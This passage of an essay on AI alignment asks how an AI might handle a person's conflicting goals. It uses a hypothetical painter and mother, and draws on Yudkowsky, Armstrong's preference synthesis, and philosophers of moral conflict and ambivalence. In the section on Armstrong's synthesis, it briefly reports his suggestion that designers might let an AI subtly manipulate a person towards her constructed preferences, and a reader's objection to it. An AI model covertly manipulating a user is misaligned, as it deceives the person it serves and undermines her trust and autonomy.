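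Later research gives the association qualified support. *The Role of Inter-goal Conflict in Depressive Symptomatology* (Iszard, 2021) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal as finding that people with more conflict score higher on depression and negative emotion and lower on adaptive functioning. Iszard's own systematic review of 10 studies, selected from 122 records, found that conflict between goals was associated with depressive symptoms, with small to medium effects. However, the findings were mixed, and the longitudinal studies did not support a causal link.

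Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, compared goal conflict with related conditions. Their review found the strongest evidence of harm for ambivalence about a goal and for a gap between a person's actual and ideal selves. It also found strong evidence that people benefit from pursuing goals that are truly their own. The evidence was weakest for goal conflict, which is what Ines has. She wants both her painting and her family, and they compete for her time, but she isn't ambivalent about either.

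The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey of more than 200 young adults that measured conflict between goals and ambivalence separately. Each was associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression, but neither predicted that the symptoms would get worse over the following month. A month is short, and Emmons and King did find a link over a year, though with psychosomatic complaints. Distress might also cause the conflict. A depressed person has less energy to pursue two goals at once, so the goals may start to interfere with each other. People prone to negative feelings might also report more conflict and more symptoms, whatever their goals.

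The largest of these samples had almost no link between goal conflict and life satisfaction. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, gave one online questionnaire to 846 Chinese college students and found a correlation of −0.07, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation between students. Conflict was more closely related to mixed emotions (0.38), meaning feeling good and bad at the same time. Once the analysis included mixed emotions, conflict had no significant direct association with satisfaction. Sun and colleagues conclude that conflict reduces satisfaction only when it stirs up mixed emotions. This is plausible, but which came first can't be determined from a single questionnaire. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* also found no significant effect of goal conflict on life satisfaction.

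Sun and colleagues found that mixed emotions went with a steeper drop in satisfaction among students who described everyday activities more abstractly (a slope of −0.25) than among those who described them more concretely (−0.08, which was not significant). They suggest, roughly, that thinking in more general terms makes mixed feelings easier to bear, because the more abstract thinkers were more satisfied overall, but the slopes point in the opposite direction.

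*The Take Control Course*, a paper on group therapy for common mental health problems, argues that enduring conflict between goals undermines a person's control over her life, which can cause distress. Its example is an anxious mother who wants to let her daughter do normal things but also wants to keep her safe, and who becomes reluctant to let the girl leave the house. It adds that many parents probably have the same conflict but manage it with some balance and flexibility. If so, the mother might recover by becoming more flexible while still wanting both things.

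The evidence gives an AI a reason to find out whether Ines is suffering, and to help if she is. It gives much less reason to end her conflict. All of these studies were observational, and none tested whether ending a conflict made the person feel better. Much of the harm may also come from brooding instead of acting, which an AI could reduce by finding her a studio near home or someone to collect the children on Thursdays. A person can trivially avoid conflict between goals by caring about less, but that would hardly count as help.

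### Why an AI might want a single ranking

Yudkowsky's claim that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function appears in a comment about what a programmer can use. He imagines a philosophy student who advises a chess programmer to have the program make "good moves". When asked to be more specific, the student says that a good move is wise, highly informed, and will not later turn out to be bad. The programmer instead needs a test that a computer could apply to a position to tell whether it counts as a win. With that test, a program can approximate the full calculation even if it is far too long to carry out. An instruction to do right by both sides of Ines is rather like the student's advice, because it does not give the programmer such a test.

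Yudkowsky also argues that some inconsistencies must be resolved before an AI can give useful advice. People tend to feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, and judgments of this kind can lead to circular preferences. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that a point of painting and a point of family were worth the same to Ines. If she had Studio and considered Home, she would see a loss of 9 points and a gain of 9. With losses counting double, the move would feel like −9. Moving from Home to Studio would also feel like −9, so she would seem deeply attached to whichever life she had. Yudkowsky would convert these feelings about gains and losses into judgments of the lives themselves, which would remove a real distortion but leave the two lives tied at 11 points each.

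Money-pump arguments are meant to show that a person without a consistent and complete ranking of their options can be exploited. Ines, for example, might swap Halves for Studio and then Studio for Drift. Neither swap is worse for both parts of her, but Drift is worse for both than Halves.

The main reply is that an AI can take a definite action without a complete ranking, as it could with the pizza toppings. For Ines, it could discard any life if another available life is better for both parts of her, then offer her the rest and protect her skills and relationships while she decides. Yudkowsky's programmer would have no reason to object, because this rule is as computable as a test for checkmate.

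The rule works less well for decisions that are too small and frequent to ask her about. If an AI manages her calendar, it has to keep some evenings free for painting and others for school concerts, and over a year its choices will favour one side or split the time in some proportion. It could ask her for a rough division of her time and follow that. The division would apply only to her calendar, and she could set and revise it without ranking her possible lives.

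The premise that rationality requires a utility function is also disputed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a "preferentist" approach to AI in four theses. One is that rational agency can be characterized as maximizing expected utility, or choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The paper argues that alignment research needs to go beyond approaches that treat preferences as basic.

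Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, wants a utility function for a different reason. He accepts that human preferences are very far from being one, but he thinks utility functions are much more stable than other goals when an agent can modify itself, and easier to transfer between agents or situations. He also expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future. If so, it would be better to construct a stable version deliberately than to let unstable preferences drift until they happened to settle. This is probably the most serious argument for resolving conflicts early, but it depends on his forecast, since there is much less hurry if people's values can stay open for a long time.

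### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's research agenda describes how an AI might construct a utility function for one person. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview with him, presents the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inferring about what the person wants, and its designers supply the assumptions the inference needs.

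The AI starts by collecting what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists within a person's own mental model of the world and compares situations that differ in only one respect, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because behaviour alone can't establish what someone wants, since the same act could come from an odd preference or from a mistake in pursuing an ordinary one. To find more partial preferences, the AI asks the person short hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb her as little as possible, because a long series of questions could create new preferences. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly she holds it.

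The AI also has to deal with false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, the AI records happiness and respect as what he wants. It steers him away from the relationship if it would bring him neither. It would handle Lonnie's craving for milk in much the same way.

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. This is difficult even in principle. One reader said he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

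The AI then has to normalize the preferences by putting their strengths on a common scale. Armstrong leaves the method open. It might follow some general principle or use the trade-offs that the person herself makes between preferences. Preferences about extreme situations count for less, because people understand them less well. Finally, the AI multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results.

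Armstrong doesn't expect contradictions to cause much trouble at this point. He thinks preferences are very rarely utterly opposed, and that the weighted sum will naturally produce a compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. The AI combines these in the same way and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI sorts preferences by level and aggregates them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has a utility function over whole histories of the world. A weak higher-level preference need not override a strong ordinary one. Fred's hope to hate nobody would therefore reduce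 the weight of his hatred, whereas CEV's clauses would exclude the hatred altogether. Armstrong's approach is also gentler on a woman who is ashamed of her ambition, because her ambition would keep some weight.

Armstrong warns that if an AI announces, "this is what you really prefer", most of us will answer "no!". He suggests involving the person in constructing the function, and adds that if the designers are confident that the function is fairly safe, they might want the AI to manipulate her subtly towards it. A reader objected that she would trust the AI less if she found out. Armstrong also acknowledges that the AI constructs this function rather than discovering it, and that the construction involves some arbitrary choices. The AI would therefore be moving Ines towards a ranking that its designers had partly invented.

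### Ines as a weighted sum

Ines's table shows how much can depend on the last steps. Suppose that the AI has treated her two columns as comparable and has settled on a weight *w* for painting, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *w* for family. The total for each life is

*U* = *w* × (painting score) + (1 − *w*) × (family score).

Studio then scores 10*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 9*w*. Home scores *w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 9*w*. Halves scores 6 and Drift scores 3 whatever the weight. Halves beats Studio when *w* is below 5/9 and beats Home when *w* is above 4/9.

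| Weight on painting | Studio | Home | Halves | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.60 | 6.40 | 6 | Home |
| 0.45 | 5.05 | 5.95 | 6 | Halves |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 6 | Halves |
| 0.55 | 5.95 | 5.05 | 6 | Halves |
| 0.60 | 6.40 | 4.60 | 6 | Studio |

Halves has the highest total only for weights between about 0.44 and 0.56, which is one ninth of the range. Just above that band, the painting part's score rises from 6 to 10 and the family part's falls from 6 to 1. Just below it, the reverse happens. A small change in the weight can therefore give one part almost everything it wants and the other almost nothing.

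Several of Armstrong's steps could produce a change of that size. If Ines mildly wishes she cared less about painting, and the AI responds by lowering painting's weight from 0.50 to 0.43, Home wins by 6.13 to 6. Painting still has 43% of the weight, but she would hardly paint again. Normalization can also change the result. If the weights were equal but the AI stretched all the painting scores by 30%, Studio would beat Halves by 7 to 6.9. Reflection may also change the weights.

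Being unsure of the weight wouldn't lead an AI to choose Halves either. Each total is linear in *w*, so an AI that averaged over its guesses would act as if the average guess were correct. If it thought 0.4 and 0.8 were equally likely, it would choose Studio, just as it would if it were certain of 0.6.

Someone who favours the weighted sum could reply that these jumps are harmless, because the totals are almost equal near the boundary and an AI that chose the wrong option there would lower the total very little. At a weight of 0.56, Studio's total is only 0.04 higher than Halves'. The loss is small if the total measures what is good for Ines. But the dispute is about whether any total does, and for the part of her that loses, the difference between 6 and 1 is large.

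Armstrong's altruist does better because he has a very good compromise in online gaming, which satisfies his aggression and takes very little away from his charity work. If Halves had scored 9 for both of Ines's parts, it would have won at any weight between 1/9 and 8/9. If it had scored 5 for both, it would have lost at every weight, even though neither Studio nor Home would have been better for both parts. A weighted sum selects a compromise when it gives both parts most of what they want, but the conflicts that trouble people most usually have no such compromise.

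Another of Armstrong's formulas would give a quite different result for Ines. He distinguishes preferences about the world from preferences about one's own identity, which he considers more fragile, and suggests that an AI could combine identity preferences with a "smoothmin" instead of a sum. A smoothmin is a smoothed minimum, so a life's score depends mostly on the preference it satisfies least. Both of Ines's aims could count as identity preferences, since she wants to be a painter and to be the one who cares for her family. With a plain minimum, Studio and Home score 1 each, Drift scores 3 and Halves scores 6. Halves wins, and even Drift beats Studio and Home, the two lives that the weighted sum prefers across most of its range.

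Armstrong says the person's own exchange rate between her preferences should ultimately determine how to combine them, but Ines may not have one. He acknowledges that the synthesis leaves many such choices open, and hopes they won't matter much as long as every version avoids disasters. None of Ines's four lives is a disaster, so his safeguards would probably allow any of them, and the designers' choice of formula could determine which one she gets.

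## The case for keeping the conflict

If the designers' choice of formula can determine which life Ines gets, an AI might do better without a formula. It could model both of her aims at full strength and recommend only options that conflict with neither. Most of the arguments for this come from philosophers who were not thinking about AI. Some argue that an outweighed claim can still have force, others that certain goods have no common measure, and others that being torn can be part of who a person is.

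### What a losing claim leaves behind

Bernard Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If Ines finds that she has written down two departure times for the same bus, she can check the timetable and drop the wrong one, and she has no reason to miss it. But a desire can persist after she decides against it. If she goes to a concert instead of seeing a friend, she may still wish she had seen the friend, even though she would make the same choice again.

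Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. In Greek legend, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Williams thought a man in that position could be sure he had acted for the best and still lie awake regretting it, and that his regret need not be a mistake. He saw how a person feels in such a situation as part of what makes them admirable or not. On this view, an AI that worked out which of Ines's aims should win and deleted the other would be treating her conflict like the one about the bus.

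Many philosophers have suspected that a real conflict of obligations involves a contradiction. Suppose someone ought to do *a*, ought to do *b*, and cannot do both. If separate obligations always combine, she ought to do *a* and *b* together. But if nobody can be obligated to do the impossible, it is false that she ought to do them together. Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that obligations always combine. The same solution seems natural for Ines, who can want a full life of painting and want a full life with her family without wanting the impossible life that contains both.

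Ruth Barcan Marcus made a different argument in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She described a card game in which two players each turn up a card, black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the rules conflict. But with a lucky shuffle, the players could finish a game without any conflict. Marcus counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. By this standard Ines's two aims are consistent, since she could satisfy both in a world with longer weeks.

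Marcus argued that we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that our obligations conflict less often. An AI that kept both of Ines's aims could follow this advice without ranking them. It could ask whether her family could join her at the residency abroad, or whether she could attend for four half-years instead of two full years.

Critics accept that people have the feelings Williams describes but dispute what follows from them. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) argues that a person who did the right thing may owe someone an apology without having done anything wrong. It accepts that some decisions are so hard that no sane person could come through them undamaged, but denies that this makes them dilemmas in which every option is wrong.

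These objections have some force, because regret can be misplaced. A man who grew up believing that rest is sinful may regret every holiday he takes. But the case for keeping Ines's outweighed aim does not depend on her regret. A reason that is outweighed in one set of circumstances may be decisive in another. If Ines chooses Home, her children will eventually leave, and an AI that had deleted her wish to paint from its model would then have little to suggest.

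### Goods without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) ends by defending what is now called value pluralism. Berlin held that people have several ultimate ends, that these can conflict, and that choosing one may mean permanently sacrificing another. He regarded the belief in a final harmony of all values as an illusion. If he was right, more knowledge would not give Ines a life that lacks nothing of value, and Smith's hope that fully rational people would agree on one answer seems less well founded.

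Two things can be compared even if they have no common measure. A lifetime of serious painting is better than one dull afternoon with a distant cousin, although no unit measures both. Ines can compare some of her lives, but when she compares Studio with Home, neither seems better, and there is an argument that they are not equal either.

The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses this "small-improvement argument" in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). It can be applied to Ines as follows.

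1. After full reflection, Ines judges that Studio is not better than Home and that Home is not better than Studio.
2. Studio-plus is the same as Studio except that her daughter spends Saturday mornings there. This raises the family score from 1 to 2 and leaves the painting score at 10, so Studio-plus is better than Studio.
3. Ines still does not judge Studio-plus to be better than Home.
4. If Studio and Home were equally good, anything better than Studio would be better than Home.
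5. Studio and Home are therefore not equally good.

The argument leaves open how they are related. They may be incomparable. Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal. To support this, she compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. A series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, could run from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, so if neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par.

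Arguing by a series of tiny steps is risky, since a similar series would prove that a man with no hair isn't bald. Some philosophers therefore think that "better than" is merely vague in such cases. Others think one option is better and we just don't know which. Similarly, one of two suitcases can be heavier even if you can't tell which, and you still won't be able to tell after someone slips a letter into one of them.

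The explanation matters to an AI because it affects what would help. If Studio and Home were equal, the AI could toss a coin, and the Saturday mornings would be enough to decide between them. If Ines lacked a fact, the AI should look for it. If the lives are on a par or incomparable, looking harder won't reveal a winner, and tossing a coin would treat a serious loss as if it didn't matter. Ignorance of ordinary facts is a less plausible explanation once the AI has extrapolated what Ines would want if she knew them. She might still not know which life is better, if there is a truth about that, but then an AI that assigned a weight would be guessing.

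### When being torn is part of the person

Frankfurt regarded ambivalence as a disease of the will and wholeheartedness as its health. David Velleman's *Identification and Identity* (2002) answers him with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who desperately loved his father and also violently hated him. He repeatedly did things and then undid them, or had a thought and then contradicted it. Freud diagnosed a split personality caused by a battle between love and hate.

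Velleman thinks the man was suffering from something close to Frankfurt's cure, which is to take one side of a conflict and treat the opposing desire as an outsider, even though the case at first seems to support Frankfurt. He points out that Freud blamed the illness on how the man dealt with his hatred. The man acknowledged only his love. He insisted that his thoughts of harm coming to his father were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes, and he described them as foreign and repugnant to him. He directed his hostile feelings at Freud and at himself instead. He even spoke of a criminal act that he remembered committing but did not recognize as his own.

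In Frankfurt's defence, he never recommended repression. He wanted people to reject a desire consciously, which the Rat Man did not do. Velleman suspects that conscious rejection would hardly have been healthier. He argues that when we are angry with someone we love, we do better to let the anger mix with our other feelings for that person, which can soften it, than to keep it apart, where it stays as it was. Velleman also thinks that wholeheartedness attracts us partly because we are afraid of our own mixed feelings.

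One case history from Freud is weak evidence about minds in general. Velleman knows this, and says that the lesson is common sense and doesn't depend on Freud's theory. The lesson is at least a reason for caution about any procedure that removes a disowned desire and then consults the person who remains, as CEV does with Fred's hatred. Such a procedure doesn't reveal what the hatred would have become if Fred had faced it. In *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, Lippitt (2015) extends Velleman's point, arguing that one important kind of forgiveness, of oneself as well as of others, involves an ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with wholeheartedness.

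Logi Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) goes further than Velleman. Gunnarsson counts a person as ambivalent between two ways of life if both matter fundamentally to her and she cannot reach any overall verdict, including the verdict that they are equally worthwhile. He also requires that each way of life promote values that the other undermines. His example extends the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent working undercover in the Mafia comes to value the criminal life. Ines's conflict is milder, since painting does not undermine the value of family. Gunnarsson chose a severe kind of conflict so that his case would be harder to make, and he expects his defence to cover milder ones.

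He distinguishes five ways of reacting to ambivalence. The table applies them to Ines.

| Reaction | What Ines would do | What would happen to the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Choose Studio or Home and stop counting the other aim | It would end |
| Transformation | Choose a compromise such as Halves and endorse it completely | It would end |
| Residual ambivalence | Choose one life or a compromise, and feel the loss of what it leaves out | She would have a verdict, with regret |
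| Division | Pursue each aim separately and stop weighing them against each other | She would no longer try to settle it |
| Radical ambivalence | Pursue each aim separately while still trying to decide between them | It would continue |

Ines could spend every week the same way under transformation, residual ambivalence, division and radical ambivalence, so an AI could not tell from her calendar whether she had settled her conflict. It would have to ask her, or know her very well.

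Gunnarsson argues that only radical ambivalence lets an ambivalent person be true to herself. In his view, she would cut off something she values by choosing one life or a compromise. If she stopped comparing the lives, she would give up her ambivalence, which may be central to who she is. To answer the worry that ambivalence leads to paralysis, he imagines a Brasco who is a policeman in Berlin on workdays and a criminal in New York at weekends. When this Brasco sees a crime in Berlin, he stops it without hesitation and returns to his deliberations when things are quiet.

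The example shows that a divided person can act decisively, though he still harms the people he robs in New York. The argument about being true to oneself is less convincing. Gunnarsson's ambivalent person is still trying to reach a verdict, so the wish to stop being ambivalent is also part of who she is. An AI that protected her ambivalence for its own sake would be working against that wish. Gunnarsson accepts that she may simply come to a decision one day, but he objects to anyone demanding it of her. He leaves open whether radical ambivalence is compatible with a good or moral life.

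Most defenders of ambivalence make only a limited claim. In *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self* (2011), Marino argues against Frankfurt that valuing things that cannot exist together need not be irrational or self-undermining. Gunnarsson reads her and Velleman as defending only residual ambivalence, in which the person has decided but still feels the loss of the option they rejected.

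*In Praise of Ambivalence* (Coates 2023) disputes the charges that ambivalent people cannot settle their wills in the way autonomy requires, cannot fully affirm their lives, and defeat their own purposes. Coates denies that ambivalence as such is a fault in the will. Someone torn between self-realization and obligations to her family will find reasons on both sides if she responds to all the reasons she has. If she felt no pull from the side she decided against, she would be missing some of those reasons. This fits Ines well, though it justifies her in feeling the pull of both aims, not in never choosing. It also gives an AI grounds for suspicion if an extrapolated Ines feels no conflict at all.

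Ambivalence may save someone's life. Ventham and Coninx, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, argue that helpers can sometimes do more for a suicidal person by encouraging ambivalence than by eliminating it. A person who has stopped wanting to live is better off with mixed feelings than with a settled wish to die. The example is a serious problem for any scheme that treats less conflict as an improvement whichever side wins, though it does not show that conflict is good in general.

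### Does ambivalence improve judgment?

In *The Ambivalent Mind Can Be a Wise Mind* (2013), Laura Rees and colleagues reported that emotional ambivalence made people's judgments more accurate. According to Lehigh University's *To Lead or Not to Lead?*, people in this research who felt both happy and sad about a situation were more open to alternative perspectives than people who felt only happy or only sad, and considering several perspectives helped them judge.

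Related research does not repeat that comparison. PsyPost's *New psychology research indicates that ambivalent people make less biased judgments* (2021) covers a study that treated ambivalence as a lasting personality trait. Schneider, who wrote the study, thinks the trait probably influenced the judgments rather than the reverse, but wants more experiments to test this and does not yet know whether the effect extends to decision-making. The British Psychological Society's *What does an ambivalent mood do to your problem-solving skills?* describes an experiment by Guarana and Hernandez in which participants who connected their mixed feelings with the problem in front of them paid it more attention and were more likely to solve it, but only if they scored low on self-control.

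We can't learn much about Ines from this research, because feeling happy and sad for an hour while making estimates is different from wanting two lives for twenty years. Improving someone's estimates would also be a poor reason to keep them torn. But the research does weaken the assumption that an ambivalent person must be thinking badly, and it gives an AI some reason to consult Ines while she still wants both lives.

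However, ambivalence is often distressing. According to Zimmerman (2016), most people want to resolve their mixed feelings, but they sometimes create ambivalence without realizing it, to protect themselves from disappointment when they badly want something. Ines might be emphasizing her family's needs because she is afraid her paintings are no good. An AI that wants to respect her conflict should first check that she isn't using it to avoid something.

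### Acting on what every part accepts

A designer can turn these arguments into a rule. The AI ranks one option above another only if no part of the person scores it lower and at least one part scores it higher. If neither option passes this test, the AI leaves the pair unranked. Formally, if *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the score part *i* gives option *x*, then *x* ranks above *y* when *s*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *s*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i* and *s*ᵢ(*x*) > *s*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one *i*.

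For Ines, this rule gives the same result as applying Yudkowsky's coherence rules to the conflict within her. Halves ranks above Drift, and Studio, Home and Halves stay open. But a designer can adopt this rule without accepting the rest of CEV.

The rule needs much less information than a weighted sum does, because it uses only the order of the scores within each column. Multiplying every painting score by 1.3, which moved Ines from Halves to Studio under equal weights, changes nothing here. One life ranks above another exactly when its weighted total is at least as high at every weight from 0 to 1, and higher at some of them, so the AI does not act on any comparison that depends on a weight it would have to invent.

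Economists have a similar method for people whose choices are inconsistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions", such as the wording of a question or the time of day, which may affect the choice without changing the options. They define *x* as unambiguously chosen over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions and the other options.

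The relation "unambiguously chosen over" can't form a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions, meaning that she never chose the second topping in each pair when the first was available. Offered all three, she couldn't choose any of them. Since she does choose one, at least one of the three claims must be false. Arbital's diner, whose choices between two toppings at a time form a cycle, must therefore break that pattern when all three are available.

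Bernheim and Rangel's relation is based on choices, whereas the rule for Ines is based on how well each life serves her parts. If Ines could have had Halves all along and went on living in Drift, she has chosen Drift over Halves at least once, so Halves is no longer unambiguously chosen over Drift. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that a person made under a misunderstanding or without noticing the alternatives, and Ines may never have considered Halves as something she could organize. An AI that used their relation would have to find out whether she had. It could avoid that question by using the parts' scores instead, but these are far harder to observe than choices.

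The rule permits both swaps in the money pump described earlier, which takes Ines from Halves to Studio and then to Drift. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) points to a remedy, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Ines would then refuse Drift, because it is worse than Halves, which she gave up. To apply this remedy, the AI has to remember which options she has turned down, but it doesn't need a complete ranking of her options.

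### What an obstructive part can do

Under this rule, any part of a person can block a ranking, including a part the person would be better off without. Suppose one part of a man wants heroin and the rest of him wants to be free of it. The part that wants heroin will score treatment below using, however much treatment would help him, so the AI cannot rank treatment higher. Fred's hatred of Steve could block rankings in the same way.

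Some of these cases disappear once the AI has corrected the person's errors, because a craving may depend on an expectation of relief that the drug no longer provides. Others concern harm to somebody else. Steve's safety should not depend on how Fred's options rank for Fred, and an AI can refuse to help with a murder without settling what Fred wants. The remaining cases are cravings that survive correction and mainly harm the person who has them. A designer could deny a blocking vote to any desire that the person disowns on reflection, which would deal with Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But the same rule would deny a vote to the ambition of the woman who is ashamed of it. Keeping the disowned desire in the model without a vote seems a reasonable compromise, because the AI could then restore the vote if her shame faded.

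How the designer divides a person into parts matters just as much. Suppose the AI decides that Ines has a third part, which likes an easy life and scores Drift at 8 and Halves at 4. Halves no longer ranks above Drift, and the AI can't rank any of her lives above another. Apart from ties, adding a part can remove rankings but never create one.

If a person has enough parts, the rule could leave almost every pair of options unranked. If each of *n* parts ordered the options at random, without ties, the chance that all of them agreed about a given pair would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is a half for two parts, a quarter for three and 1 in 512 for ten. Real parts belong to one person and do not order options at random. Both of Ines's parts would score a serious illness or a house fire very low, so the rule can still help her avoid disasters even when it cannot choose her career.

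A designer who wants more guidance can narrow the range of weights. Suppose Ines can't give an exact weight but is sure, after reflection, that painting deserves between 0.3 and 0.5. Across that range Studio totals between 3.7 and 5.5, always below Halves's 6, so the AI can now rule out Studio as well as Drift. Home's total falls from 7.3 to 5.5 as the weight on painting rises, which puts it above Halves at one end of the range and below it at the other, so both stay open. This brings back the common scale that the rule had avoided, but in a looser form. Because the range comes from Ines, the AI should not narrow it just to get an answer.

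The charge that the rule favours the status quo is only partly fair. The rule itself gives no special standing to the life someone already has, and in Ines's case it rules out only her present life. The bias arises when a designer adds that the AI may act only to make improvements that every part accepts. If Ines were already living in Home, every move would be worse for her family part, so the AI would treat her as settled and never help her to leave, just because she started there.

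To avoid this, the AI has to read "unranked" as permission to help with any open option instead of as an instruction to do nothing. If Ines in Home asks for help finding a studio, the AI should help as readily as it would help her stay. It should also tell her when an option is about to close, so she doesn't lose Studio without deciding against it.

### A record of the conflict and a conflicted person

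A scheme that keeps conflicts could also prevent someone from changing. Velleman discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, so he thinks that an older man who asked her to revoke it would not be the man she made the promise to. An AI that held Ines at sixty to the conflict she had at thirty-five would be in much the same position as the nobleman's wife.

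Velleman rejects the idea that a person ceases to exist when a central commitment ends. Frankfurt wrote that Agamemnon betrayed himself so completely by sacrificing his daughter that the man he had been no longer existed. Velleman replies that the legend would lose much of its power if the man who made the sacrifice were not the same man his wife later murdered. People survive inner conflict, just as they survive betraying themselves, and an AI should expect the same of Ines.

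An AI can therefore keep a record of Ines's conflict without keeping her conflicted. The record is part of the AI's model, and it includes both aims, how much each has mattered to her, and which comparisons she could not make. She might stop painting at forty and feel entirely at peace while the record still lists painting.

Williams, Berlin and Chang support keeping a record of the conflict. Their arguments give an AI reason not to pretend that a losing aim was an error or that two lives can be measured on one scale, but no reason to discourage Ines from making up her mind. Gunnarsson comes closer to defending the conflict itself, but he objects only to pressuring the person to end it. If Ines finds her divided week painful and wants to choose, an AI that kept arguing the other side so that she stayed undecided would be manipulating her as much as one that nudged her towards Home.

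One risk of keeping a record of the conflict is that an AI might cite it too often. Once Ines has finally settled on Studio, she does not want to be reminded of her family's needs every evening. The AI also should not expect the record to become empty. *Emotional Self-Dissonance* (2026) argues that the projects, relationships and habits through which things matter to us mostly hold together, but that tensions within them are inevitable. Ines may settle the conflict between painting and family and then find herself torn between painting and teaching. Suppose her brother asks, ten years after she chose Studio, whether their mother could live with her. The AI should still know that caring for her family was once half of what she wanted, and it should ask her what she wants now.

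## Giving each part of the person a vote or a share

An AI that keeps both of Ines's aims on record and asks what she wants will sometimes get no answer, because she is torn. It could then give each aim a vote or a share of influence and act on the result, so no one would have to decide which aim should win. One proposal for personal CEV works similarly, but its voters are whole versions of a person rather than parts of her.

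### Too many voices

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel criticized theories that define a person's good as whatever an ideal version of her would advise. One of his objections, which Muehlhauser and Williamson also apply to personal CEV, is that there are "too many voices". People's outlooks change, so Ines has one ideal version at 25, another at 35 and another at 60, and their advice may conflict. Picking one, say the oldest, looks arbitrary. Combining them requires a way to trade off what they want. The claim that they would all agree is substantial and needs its own defence.

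Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament of selves. The AI simulates many versions of Ines, starting from different times in her life and following different paths of development. It appoints some of these versions to the parliament, where they vote on choices and make trades. Because each member lives only one life, the proposal avoids Sobel's worry about an adviser who must live many lives with amnesia in between. Muehlhauser and Williamson say only that they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. Commenting on their article, Yudkowsky said he thought a parliament was appealing because a programmer might be able to implement it, even for a single person, and not because it was a plausible ultimate theory of ethics.

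Muehlhauser and Williamson also list some problems. A member who has painted for forty years has not lived the other lives and may misjudge them. If most of the paths would drive a person insane, appointing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Simulations accurate enough to be useful might also be beings we owe something to.

A vote among simulated versions of Ines might also fail to settle her conflict. If the AI simulates a hundred versions of her, and seventy end up devoted to painting and thirty to family, they have something to vote on. But if reflection leaves all hundred as torn as she is, they will all agree and still not know what to do. A parliament of versions suits someone whose future values are unpredictable (Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread"), but someone with a stable conflict needs a parliament whose members represent her parts.

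### How a parliament would bargain

Nick Bostrom suggested the model for such a parliament in 2006, for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and developed it with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide.

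Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that includes vertebrates, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the clams, which have a 50% chance. They expect her parliament to settle on the curry. Few delegates would put it first, but none would strongly object to it, and most badly want to avoid one of the other dishes.

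The voting rule, "proportional chances voting", gives the delegates a reason to compromise. An option with 30% of the votes gets a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has something to gain from a deal with a small minority. Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate as if this lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

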